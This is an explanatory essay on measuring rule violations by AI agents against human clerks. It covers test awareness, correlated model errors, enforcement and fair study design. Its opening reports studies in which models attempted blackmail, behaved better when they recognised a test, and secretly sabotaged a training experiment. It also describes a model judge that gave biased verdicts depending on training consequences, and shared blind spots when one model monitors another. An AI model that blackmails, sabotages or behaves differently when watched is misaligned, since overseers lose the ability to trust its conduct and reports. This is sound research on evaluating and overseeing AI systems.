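A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic added a notice to one blackmail scenario asking Claude Opus 4 to work out whether the situation was a test or real. The model concluded that the situation was real in 107 of 500 runs and a test in 324. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

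The gap is suggestive, but the model itself classified the runs as real or as tests. It might have called the situation real because it was already inclined to act, and its written reasoning may not show what drove the decision. Lynch and colleagues describe a more direct experiment on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, which suggests that it had refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised the test.

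Recognising a test doesn't always go with better behaviour. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. Still, Ozer and colleagues can't rule out that newer models cheated less in their experiment because they recognised it as a test.

People who join a study usually know they are in one. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* found that misleading people about what a study was for made little difference to how much they cheated, but those participants still knew that researchers would see their answers. Screening radiologists behaved quite differently when they read the same mammograms as a test, so knowing about a test can change people's results too. Nobody knows whether this effect is equally large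 for people and AI systems, so we can't assume that it cancels out when we compare them.

### A matched experiment

The contradictory programming tasks would suit a fair comparison, because human programmers could do them too and software can check the code in the same way. The experiment might look like this:

| | Human programmers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One contradictory task hidden among ordinary ones | The same set of tasks, in a new session each time |
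| Instructions | The same text, with or without permission to report that a task is impossible | The same text |
| Stakes | No bonus or $50 for passing every test | The same offer in the instructions |
| Chance of being caught | A truthful statement that a person will review none, a tenth or all of the work | The same statement |
| Awareness of being tested | Half know it is a test and half take it for ordinary paid work | Half get a notice that it is a test and half get a realistic work setting |

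Each programmer should get only one contradictory task, because anyone who finds one will look for more. An AI agent without memory can do as many as the researchers like, because it starts each one afresh. If 30% of people cheated and 40% of an agent's attempts involved cheating, the experiment would need about 360 programmers and 360 agent attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should report each model version separately, because an average over versions wouldn't describe any system that people use.

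The instructions need to make sense to both human programmers and AI agents. A message that the last three attempts failed does, but a threat to shut down and replace an agent has no clear human equivalent. Permission to report that a task is impossible also matters because without it, some programmers, and perhaps some agents, may think the employer wants the test to pass by any means.

Stakes are the hardest part to match, since $50 is worth something to a programmer and probably nothing to a model. The researchers could vary the bonus at random and measure how much each side's rate changes. If neither changes much, the mismatch matters less. Some evidence suggests the changes would be small. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* cites a well-known puzzle experiment in which neither larger rewards nor a greater chance of detection significantly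 changed how much people cheated. The AI agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment also hardly responded to pressure. But neither experiment put a person's job at risk.

The actual chance of being caught, as well as the chance stated in the instructions, has to be the same for human and AI participants. If the researchers promise to review a tenth of the work, they should pick that tenth at random from each group and apply the same penalty for violations, such as withholding the bonus. For their own count of violations, they should check all the work, including the part that participants expect nobody to read.

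For that count, people who don't know who did the work should check a sample of the code and reports. Relying on an AI judge alone would be risky. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview whether other models had followed their operators' instructions, in cases where those models had refused on ethical grounds. Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of cases when the prompt said a truthful answer would help train such refusals away, but in only 16.7% when the prompt said a wrong answer would help do so. A judge like this might excuse an AI agent for a violation it would record against a person, or the reverse.

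To keep half the programmers unaware of the test, the researchers would have to hire them for real work, get their consent in advance to occasional unannounced checks and explain everything afterwards. They can make an agent's setting realistic but can't be sure the model treats it as real. At the end, the researchers could ask the programmers and the agents whether they had suspected a test. They should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because dropping everyone who was suspicious could remove the most careful people and runs.

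Whether people or an AI agent cheat more could depend on whether they know they are being tested. Suppose 20% of programmers cheat when they know about the test and 30% when they don't, while an agent cheats in 5% of attempts when told about the test and 40% when not told. In an experiment that always announced the test, the agent would appear to cheat only a quarter as often as people, even though it would cheat more often than they do when both believed the work was real.

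## When equal rates do not mean equal harm

Suppose the benefits office audits every claim and finds that the clerks and the AI agent have the same true error rate, 1%. The agent could still do much more or much less harm than the clerks, depending on whether its errors share a cause and how quickly someone finds and fixes it.

### One fault in every claim

If the clerks' errors are independent of one another, 10,000 claims a year will contain about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the yearly total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose the agent makes no isolated errors, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update spoils every claim. The agent also averages 100 errors a year, but with a standard deviation of about 995, because it makes no errors in most years and 10,000 in about one year out of 100.

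Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. If N is the number of claims, t is the true rate and ρ is the correlation between errors on any two claims, then:

standard deviation = √(N × t × (1 − t) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

Even when the correlation ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 claims is about 100, ten times the clerks'.

Wrong payments can do more harm when many happen in the same year, because an office can correct only so many at once. The average number of errors therefore does not fully measure the harm. Suppose the office can trace and repay 500 families a year. The clerks' errors would never exceed that number, but in the agent's bad year 9,500 families would go without help. Over the long run, an average of 95 families a year would go without help under the agent, and none under the clerks.

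Shared faults also make the agent's long-run error rate hard to measure. In a good year, an audit of all 10,000 claims would find no errors and provide no information about the 1% risk. With ρ at 0.01, auditing those 10,000 claims would measure the long-run rate about as precisely as auditing 99 unrelated ones.

Clerks' errors are not fully independent either. A badly worded memo could lead all ten clerks to misapply the same rule, although some might question the memo or never read it.

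### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An office could try to limit the damage by dividing its claims among models from several companies, or by having one model check another's work. Both precautions work best if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

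Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The wrong options may have been tempting, in which case people might have chosen them too.

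*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a rough comparison of how correlated errors are among AI models and among people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a different study. Shared bias also isn't the only source of the 0.77, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just from facing the same outcomes.

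When one model monitors another, the danger is that both accept the same false claim and nobody raises an alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express how often this happens in terms of each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of false claims. That share rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

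Those two correlations, 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, are averages from tests of 15 open models. The tests read each model's judgment from its internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, mixed pairs did slightly worse. An office choosing a monitor should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

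Adding many more models may also help less than expected. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. But 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Shared judgments can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, even though every employer still turned away 75% of applicants. Human recruiters might also have rejected some of those applicants as poor candidates, but the simulation did not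 include human recruiters for comparison.

### How long a fault goes on

The harm from a shared fault grows with the speed of the work and the time it takes to stop:

errors before the repair = claims per hour × share of claims affected × hours until the repair

Suppose a misread rule spoils 5% of claims:

| | Claims per hour | Working hours until the repair | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk, with a quarterly review | 4 | 500 | 100 |
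| AI agent, with a quarterly review | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| AI agent, with a daily review | 100 | 8 | 40 |

The agent works 25 times as fast as the clerk, so the office has to repair the agent's fault within 20 hours to keep the damage below the clerk's 100 errors. The detection rate doesn't show this, because it is 100% in all three rows if the office eventually traces every affected claim.

Matching the agent's pace would take 25 clerks. If all of them misread the rule, they would also make 2,500 errors by the quarterly review, but if only one did, the total would be 100. The agent's speed is therefore most dangerous when a single judgment by the agent replaces many separate ones.

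Delay should be measured up to the repair, because a fault can keep causing harm long after somebody finds it. At the US veterans' benefits agency, the main fault in automated decisions persisted for years after an analyst reported it.

On the other hand, one fix can correct every copy of a model. If the office sends 25 clerks a memo about the misread rule and 80% of them absorb it, five will keep misreading the rule. A corrected instruction to the agent applies to every later claim. If the office has kept the agent's logs, it can also search for past claims with the same fault and decide them again.

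A shared cause can also make errors easier to find. Suppose each underpaid household has a 10% chance of complaining, whatever the others do. If 100 households are underpaid because of unrelated errors, the office will hear from about ten of them and the other 90 will stay underpaid. If one fault caused all 100 errors, the chance that nobody complains is only about 0.003%, and a single complaint could lead the office to the rest, but only if somebody looks for its cause.

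A faulty repair spreads as fast as a good one. A repair may also miss some copies, such as an old version that an office downloaded and runs on its own computers.

### Punishment and correction

Catching a clerk who falsifies files can also discourage clerks whom nobody has caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice. People break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the deterrent is:

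expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty

A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine therefore deters such a person as much as a certain fine of $100.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. Suppose the office catches 10% of clerks who break a rule, wrongly accuses 2% of those who don't, and fines everyone it accuses $1,000. The average fine is $100 for clerks who break the rule and $20 for those who obey it, so the deterrent is $80 instead of $100.

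The true rate of human violations can depend on the detection rate. If the office stopped checking the clerks' work, some might take less care or begin to cheat. A human baseline measured under one level of enforcement may not hold under another, although punishment probably has less effect on honest slips than on deliberate violations.

An AI agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an agent lacks one of the strongest restraints on human lawbreaking, the fear of personal liability, if it obeys the law only when breaking it would get the person or organisation it works for into trouble. They worry most about agents working for governments, because a human official may refuse an illegal order for fear of prosecution, while immunity rules often protect the government itself from lawsuits.

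Threats may also have little effect on AI agents, as in the contradictory programming tasks, though the agents there may not have believed the threat. But an agent doesn't need money for rent, so it lacks some of the motives that lead people to steal. O'Keefe and colleagues add that developers can design an agent to treat the law as binding even when nobody would catch a violation. They propose that governments test for this before deploying agents in sensitive roles.

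A clerk might be more careful after a reprimand, but detecting an AI system's violations reduces future ones mainly when somebody acts on the findings. The office can correct the agent's instructions, or the developer can retrain the model. If neither happens, the office could catch 80% of the agent's errors every year without reducing the number the agent makes.

Courts and regulators can also pressure the firms behind an AI system. According to Polinsky and Shavell, a firm that expects to pay for all the harm its employees cause has the right incentive to control them. The same reasoning applies to a firm that uses AI agents, but only if victims can discover the violation and prove its cause, and the firm can afford to pay.

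Insurance can weaken the incentive further. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop that some participants doubted insurers could price AI risks accurately or get their customers to reduce them, because insurers seem to have had little success in improving cybersecurity. Others thought rules based on employers' liability could work well for private companies.

A firm might also respond to a penalty by changing the violation just enough to make it hard to recognise. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models this mathematically, with a regulator that has to detect each redesigned violation afresh. AI monitoring can end the cycle of redesign if the regulator invests enough in it, but with less investment it may only give the regulator more work.

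### Penalties that assume most people get away with it

If a regulator catches only some violations, Polinsky and Shavell show that the right fine for people who are neutral about risk is:

fine = harm ÷ chance of detection

A fine set this way is too high for anyone whose violations are easier to detect. In the original benefits office example, the office found 10% of the clerks' 200 errors and 80% of the agent's 100. Suppose each error does $100 of harm, and a regulator fines the office for every error in the log:

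| | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Errors in the log | 20 | 80 |
| Total fines at $1,000 per error | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Total fines at harm ÷ detection rate | $20,000 | $10,000 |

A fine of $1,000 is right for the clerks' errors, but if the same fine applied to the agent's errors, the office would pay eight times the cost of the harm they cause. The right fine for the agent's errors is $125. To set it, the regulator needs to know the detection rates for both the clerks' errors and the agent's.

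Employers' disciplinary rules can have the same problem. Suppose a company removes any worker, human or AI, after a third recorded violation. By then, a person with a 10% detection rate will have committed about 30 violations on average, while an AI agent with an 80% detection rate will have committed about four.

Fresno, California, allowed people to water their lawns on only three nights a week in summer. In 2016, 68% of households broke the rule at least once, but the city's part-time inspectors penalised only about 0.4% of violations. In 2018, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (*Man vs. Machine*, 2023) randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households either to the usual inspections or to automatic enforcement through their water meters. The meters recorded a violation whenever a household used more than a set amount of water in an hour when watering was illegal.

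| | Effect of automatic enforcement |
|---|---|
| Share of households fined | Rose from 0.1% to 14.3% |
| Violations | Fell by 17% |
| Water use | Fell by 3% |
| Complaints and disputes | Rose by 1,102% |

Households under automatic enforcement broke the rule less often than the other group but were more than 100 times as likely to be fined. Someone who compared the two groups only by their fines would have wrongly concluded that the households under automatic enforcement were far worse offenders.

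Some households faced fines at half or a quarter of the normal level, but the lower fines made little difference to violations or complaints. This fits a view that Becker mentions as common among people with judicial experience, that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity. The fines may also have been hard to notice, because they appeared on the following month's water bill. After the complaints, the city suspended fines, weakened the rule and finally made automatic enforcement nearly illegal.

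### Holding AI systems to every rule

An AI agent that logs every step is in much the same position as a Fresno household with a meter. Its employer could record it breaking rules that human employees break every day without consequence. At the US veterans' agency, for example, staff often ignored the rule requiring a long written explanation of each decision.

Lawmakers may never have wanted a law to be fully enforced. Hartzog, in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, warns against perfectly enforcing laws that assume some leniency and discretion. *Law-Following AI* cites the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some broad rules because they are easy to write and administer, without expecting anyone to enforce them in full. The workshop proceedings use the example of European data protection law, where replacing selective enforcement with automatic monitoring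 could cause rarely enforced rules to have effects that legislators never intended.

Strict treatment of AI is easier to justify when violations by people go unpunished only because catching them costs too much. In Becker's analysis, how many offenders society should leave unpunished depends partly on the cost of catching and convicting them. Logs can make detection much cheaper, which removes that reason for tolerating the violation. Correcting an agent also does less obvious harm than fining or dismissing a person, and a small violation matters more if thousands of copies repeat it. *Law-Following AI* adds that lawless AI agents, unlike lawless people, are not inevitable, because developers can shape how agents behave and customers can refuse to use bad ones.

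The case is weaker when people tolerate a violation because the rule covers more than it should. An agent that follows such a rule to the letter may do its job worse than a sensible employee, without protecting anyone. Even O'Keefe and colleagues, who want agents to obey core criminal and constitutional law rigorously, doubt that agents should avoid every action they think might be illegal. They consider it far more important that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and note that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

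Punishing every recorded violation could also lead firms to keep fewer logs, which would make serious violations harder to find. An employer can avoid this by using minor violations to correct the agent and penalizing only serious ones and failures to make repairs.

When people routinely ignore a rule, the employer first has to decide whether anyone needs it. If the veterans' agency's written explanations help families appeal against wrong decisions, the agency should check for them in the work of both its staff and its software; otherwise, it should drop the requirement for both.

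## What a fair comparison has to report

If the benefits office publishes a comparison of its clerks and its AI agent, readers need enough detail to see whether a different rule, sample or set of reviewers would have changed the result. The office should give each of these items for the clerks and for the agent:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which people and which version of the agent did the work | Hurried clerks or an outdated agent could decide the result |
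| Definitions of a violation and of each severity grade | The same act has to count the same for both |
| Exposure and case mix | One side may have had more chances to err, or harder claims |
| Detection channels and the share of work they cover | An empty log may only mean that nobody looked |
| Detection rate | It shows how many violations lie behind each one in the log |
| False alarm rate | False alarms can outnumber real finds when violations are rare |
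| Corrected true rate, with a confidence interval | It shows who errs more and whether chance could explain the gap |
| Undetected remainder | Nobody can put these violations right |
| Time to detection and repair | A violation can go on doing harm until someone repairs it |
| Harm left after correction | This is what the affected families have to live with |

### A study worked through

Suppose the office randomly assigns 50,000 claims to the clerks and 50,000 to the agent over a year. Routine checks find 150 violations by the clerks and 450 by the agent, and a second person confirms each one before it enters the log. The office then picks 2,000 claims at random from each group for blind re-review. The reviewers recheck each file and interview the household without knowing who made the decision or what the routine checks found.

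They find 40 violations by the clerks, of which routine checks had caught six, and 24 by the agent, of which routine checks had caught 18. These four numbers are enough to calculate the main rates:

| | Calculation | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | Found by reviewers ÷ 2,000 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Detection rate | Already caught ÷ found by reviewers | 15% | 75% |
| Recorded rate | Already caught ÷ 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
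| Undetected remainder | Not caught before ÷ 2,000 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The re-review shows that the agent commits 40% fewer violations than the clerks, although the log records three times as many for the agent. The log can still be used to check the sample, because 150 entries for the clerks and 450 for the agent in 50,000 claims also come to 0.3% and 0.9%. A mismatch could mean that the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or that the reviewers missed violations the routine checks had caught.

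The true rates differ by 0.8 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000 + 0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.6 percentage points, so it only just excludes zero. The office would have to re-review about 3,900 claims from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The difference in undetected remainders is much clearer, at 1.4 points with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.0.

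The last two items in the reporting table need information about repairs. Suppose each violation makes a household's monthly payment wrong until someone fixes it. When the office finds a violation, it takes an average of four months to fix if a clerk committed it and one month if the agent did. Violations the office misses last a year. The clerks' violations cause 10,800 wrong monthly payments (150 × 4 + 850 × 12) and the agent's cause 2,250 (450 × 1 + 150 × 12). The clerks commit 1.7 times as many violations as the agent but cause almost five times as many wrong payments.

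### If the reviewers miss violations too

These results assume that the reviewers found every violation. Blinding makes it harder for them to favour one side, but it doesn't make violations on both sides equally easy to find. In *Detection of crown-like structures in breast adipose tissue and clinical outcomes*, pathologists examined only one tissue section per patient, so they probably missed some cases. The researchers argue that, because the review was blind, the misses did not depend on patients' characteristics. That is reasonable for tissue samples, but an agent's decisions can look quite different from a clerk's. If the agent explains its bad decisions more fluently, blind reviewers could still miss more of them.

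If the reviewers miss 20% of the clerks' violations and 40% of the agent's, dividing each rate by the share the reviewers catch gives 2.0% ÷ 0.8 = 2.5% for the clerks and 1.2% ÷ 0.6 = 2.0% for the agent. The difference shrinks to 0.5 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 1.6 even if the office knows the reviewers' detection rates exactly. If the routine checks caught nothing that the reviewers missed, the rates of undetected violations rise to 2.2% for the clerks and 1.1% for the agent.

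The *tipping point* is the gap in reviewer detection at which the verdict reverses. If the reviewers catch a share h of the clerks' violations and a share a of the agent's, the two true rates are equal when:

2.0% ÷ h = 1.2% ÷ a, so a = 0.6 × h

If the reviewers catch 80% of the clerks' violations and 48% of the agent's, the agent commits as many violations as the clerks. If they catch less than 48% of the agent's, it commits more.

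Medical researchers use tipping points when data are missing. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes varying the assumptions about missing data to find where a trial's conclusion would change. A study of drug side effects, *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, calculates how many reports in one group would have to be missing a detail for the difference between groups to disappear. According to the study, this measures how fragile a finding is but doesn't estimate how much went unrecorded.

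The office could check how close the comparison is to the tipping point by planting 100 known violations among each side's re-reviewed claims. If the reviewers found 80 of the clerks' and 60 of the agent's, their detection rate for the agent would be 0.75 times their rate for the clerks, with a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90. The whole interval is above the tipping point of 0.6, so reviewer misses alone probably wouldn't reverse the verdict. Chance could still reverse it, because the two samples of 2,000 claims are small.

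A difference can lose statistical significance well before the estimate reverses. In a simulated example in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, the confidence interval included zero once the assumed bias reached 4.7 points, but the estimate didn't reverse until 7.2. The office's result is much more fragile. If reviewers catch 80% of the clerks' violations and 78% of the agent's, the interval already includes zero. With samples of 20,000 from each side and the same violation rates, the difference would stay significant until the detection rate for the agent fell to about 56%. The tipping point would still be 48%, because a larger sample doesn't correct for the violations reviewers miss.

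The conclusion about undetected violations is more secure. If the log stays the same and the reviewers catch 80% of the clerks' violations, the agent leaves more violations undetected than the clerks only if the reviewers catch fewer than about 39% of the agent's.

### What existing checklists cover

The most detailed checklist for comparing people with AI systems concerns driving. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Researchers from driverless-car companies, insurers and universities helped write it. It requires studies to address differences in how crashes are reported for the two groups, use matching units and discuss the main sources of uncertainty. It only recommends adjusting for differences in driving conditions, although these can reverse a result.

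They also recommend giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one driverless fleet averages a million miles per crash where people average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where people average 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

If some bias remains, researchers following the checklist should test how much it matters or choose assumptions that make the driverless car look less safe. The second option guards against releasing a dangerous system, but it can hide a real improvement. In the benefits office, a cautious analyst might assume that the reviewers caught all of the clerks' violations and only 60% of the agent's. Both true rates would then be 2.0%, and the agent's advantage would disappear because of an untested assumption. Showing results for a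 range of assumptions is fairer.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a more general proposal in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They argue that people often misuse monitoring or legal compliance data to compare systems. Under their "evaluation contract", researchers must state the claim they want to support before choosing the data. They must then define the outcome, the exposure and the conditions the claim covers, and explain how events entered the data and who controlled access to them. Lin, Guo and colleagues have not yet tested the contract in a study.

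| Item | RAVE checklist | Evaluation contract |
|---|---|---|
| Violation and severity definitions | Yes | Outcome, but not severity |
| Exposure and case mix | Yes | Yes |
| Detection channels | Yes, as differences in reporting | Yes |
| Detection and false alarm rates for each side | No | No |
| Corrected rate with its interval | Uncertainty required, correction optional | No |
| Undetected remainder | No | No |
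| Time to detection | No | No |
| Harm left after correction | No | No |

Some of these gaps make sense for driving, since finding a crash sooner doesn't undo it. The missing detection rates matter more. The RAVE paper discusses adjusting human crash records for unreported crashes, but a study could satisfy every item on its checklist without giving a detection rate for either human or automated drivers.

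STARD 2015, a medical checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, comes closer. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, it covers the definitions and timing of the test and of the reference test that checks it, and the flow of patients through the study. The office could treat its routine checks as the test and the blind re-review as the reference, then fill in the checklist once for the clerks and once for the agent.

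Other checklists, including the one by Wei and colleagues, cover the human side of AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify their choice of human summary statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the AI. Without that rule, a developer could compare an AI system's average score with the weakest participant's score without explaining why. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a score, but almost none described the viewing conditions.

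A complete report can still mislead if the researchers ran many comparisons and published only the flattering ones. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo employees Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, recommends publishing the human benchmark early, ideally before the cars have driven any miles. It says researchers should also state their questions, data sources, adjustments and outcomes, and when they expect enough data for a significant result. It also recommends fixing the reporting period in advance. If an agent's true rate was 2.0% until an update in July and 0.4% afterwards, its average for the year could be 1.2%, which matches neither version's rate. The RAVE checklist has helped prompt work on an international standard, which was at an early stage in December 2025.

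### Reviewers who recognise the agent's work

A re-review is blind only if the reviewers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote each decision. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), found that people on average do not reliably distinguish AI-generated content from human work better than chance. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Staff who read the same AI agent's decisions all year may become just as good at recognizing them.

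Reviewers may check the agent's claims more closely if they distrust it and skim them if they trust it. The office could reduce clues about who handled each claim by putting every decision into the same format, while keeping the original text so it can be checked for invented facts. The office should also ask reviewers to guess who handled each claim, and it should report how often they were right.

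A high score would show that the blinding had failed, but not whether this affected the results. To test that, the office could show the same claims to another set of reviewers, labelling each claim "clerk" or "agent" at random. If reviewers found violations in 2.4% of claims labelled "agent" and 1.6% of those labelled "clerk", and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the labels would be affecting the verdicts.

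Reviewers who don't know who wrote an answer can still be impressed by the writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Reviewers should therefore check the facts of a claim before they read the explanation.

### Watching people as closely as machines

Employers can record an AI agent's every step. Doing the same to clerks would be far more intrusive, and unions have campaigned against such monitoring. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed several laws sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). SB 947 bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. Employment Practices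 Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) says the tools covered could include video, location tracking and systems that time people's work, and that some employers are exempt.

These limits are still narrow. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who calls employers' electronic monitoring a "wild west" and says much more remains to be done. An office could probably record far more of its clerks' work than most clerks would accept.

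A fair comparison requires equal re-review of both sides but not equal monitoring, because the re-review measures how much the routine checks miss on each side. In the example, the re-review covers 4% of the clerks' claims, and the reviewers examine finished decisions without watching anyone work. The office could leave out the clerks' names and promise not to use the results for discipline.

Monitoring the agent less to equalize detection rates would be a mistake. If the routine checks caught only 15% of the agent's 600 violations, the same share they catch of the clerks' violations, 510 would go undetected instead of 150.

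### Who keeps the logs

The company that supplies an agent often decides which of the agent's actions to record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a program that audits an agent's log for discrimination, and warns that the program runs on a log "that the agent's designers chose to keep". If the agent's reasoning contained a forbidden guess about someone's sex and the company didn't save that reasoning, the audit couldn't find the guess.

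Lin and colleagues note that the company running a system usually has the best data about it but also has an interest in the result. Excluding the company could make a good study impossible, so they recommend outside audits, controlled access to the data and independent replication. They also want developers to plan for evaluation before deploying a system, because information that the system never recorded may not be recoverable later.

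The benefits office keeps its own list of payments and refusals, so an outsider can draw the sample from that list instead of the supplier's log and see which records are missing. Suppose the supplier has records for only 1,900 of the agent's 2,000 sampled claims, and the reviewers find 24 violations among those. If the other 100 claims contain 16 more, the agent's total is 40, the same as the clerks'. The office should report how many records were missing and how many violations they would have to contain to change the conclusion.

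### Gaming the re-review

The US food assistance program shows what can happen when the people under review control part of the process. States re-examine about 50,000 cases a year, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA, which oversees the program, then re-examines about half of those and combines both sets of findings to estimate each state's error rate. This two-stage design resembles the re-review in the worked example, except that the states do the first stage themselves. For years, states could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones.

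Wisconsin hired a consultant to go over the cases in which its own reviewers had found errors. According to the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state admitted that it had discouraged some households from cooperating so it could drop their cases. It had also asked leading questions, applied rules selectively and given cases with errors extra scrutiny to overturn them. These practices lowered its reported error rate and earned it bonuses for three years. The Justice Department reports that Florida later paid $17.5 million to settle similar allegations.

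The problem went beyond these two states. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) found that all eight states its auditors visited had used consultants or review committees to keep errors out of their reports, and concluded that the reported national error rate was too low. The agency that runs the program objected that other factors could have reduced the states' error rates, but the auditors found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained the sudden falls. Agri-Pulse, a farming news outlet, reports that seven of the eight states with the lowest error rates in fiscal year 2014 had been clients of the same consulting firm.

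Dropping a few cases can reverse a comparison. If the benefits office excluded 20 of the clerks' 40 violations as "incomplete", the clerks' violation rate would appear to be 20 ÷ 1,980, or 1.0%, below the agent's 1.2%. USDA requires a corrective plan from any state that reviews less than 98% of its required sample. Under that rule, the office could still drop 40 of its 2,000 claims without having to file a plan, and those 40 could include every violation the reviewers found.

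The penalties that start in October 2027 will strengthen the incentive to hide errors. Brookings reports that 35 states may have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits in the first year, while six states and Washington, D.C., will pay nothing because their error rates are above 13.32%. But a state just below that threshold could save money by finding more errors.

The inspector general recommended that USDA consider having its own staff or a third party do all the reviews. The benefits office could likewise have an outside body draw the sample and choose the reviewers, and neither the office nor the agent's supplier would get a bonus that depends on the result. The outside body should publish how many cases were dropped on each side and why. If it rechecks cases with violations, it should also recheck a random sample of cases without violations.
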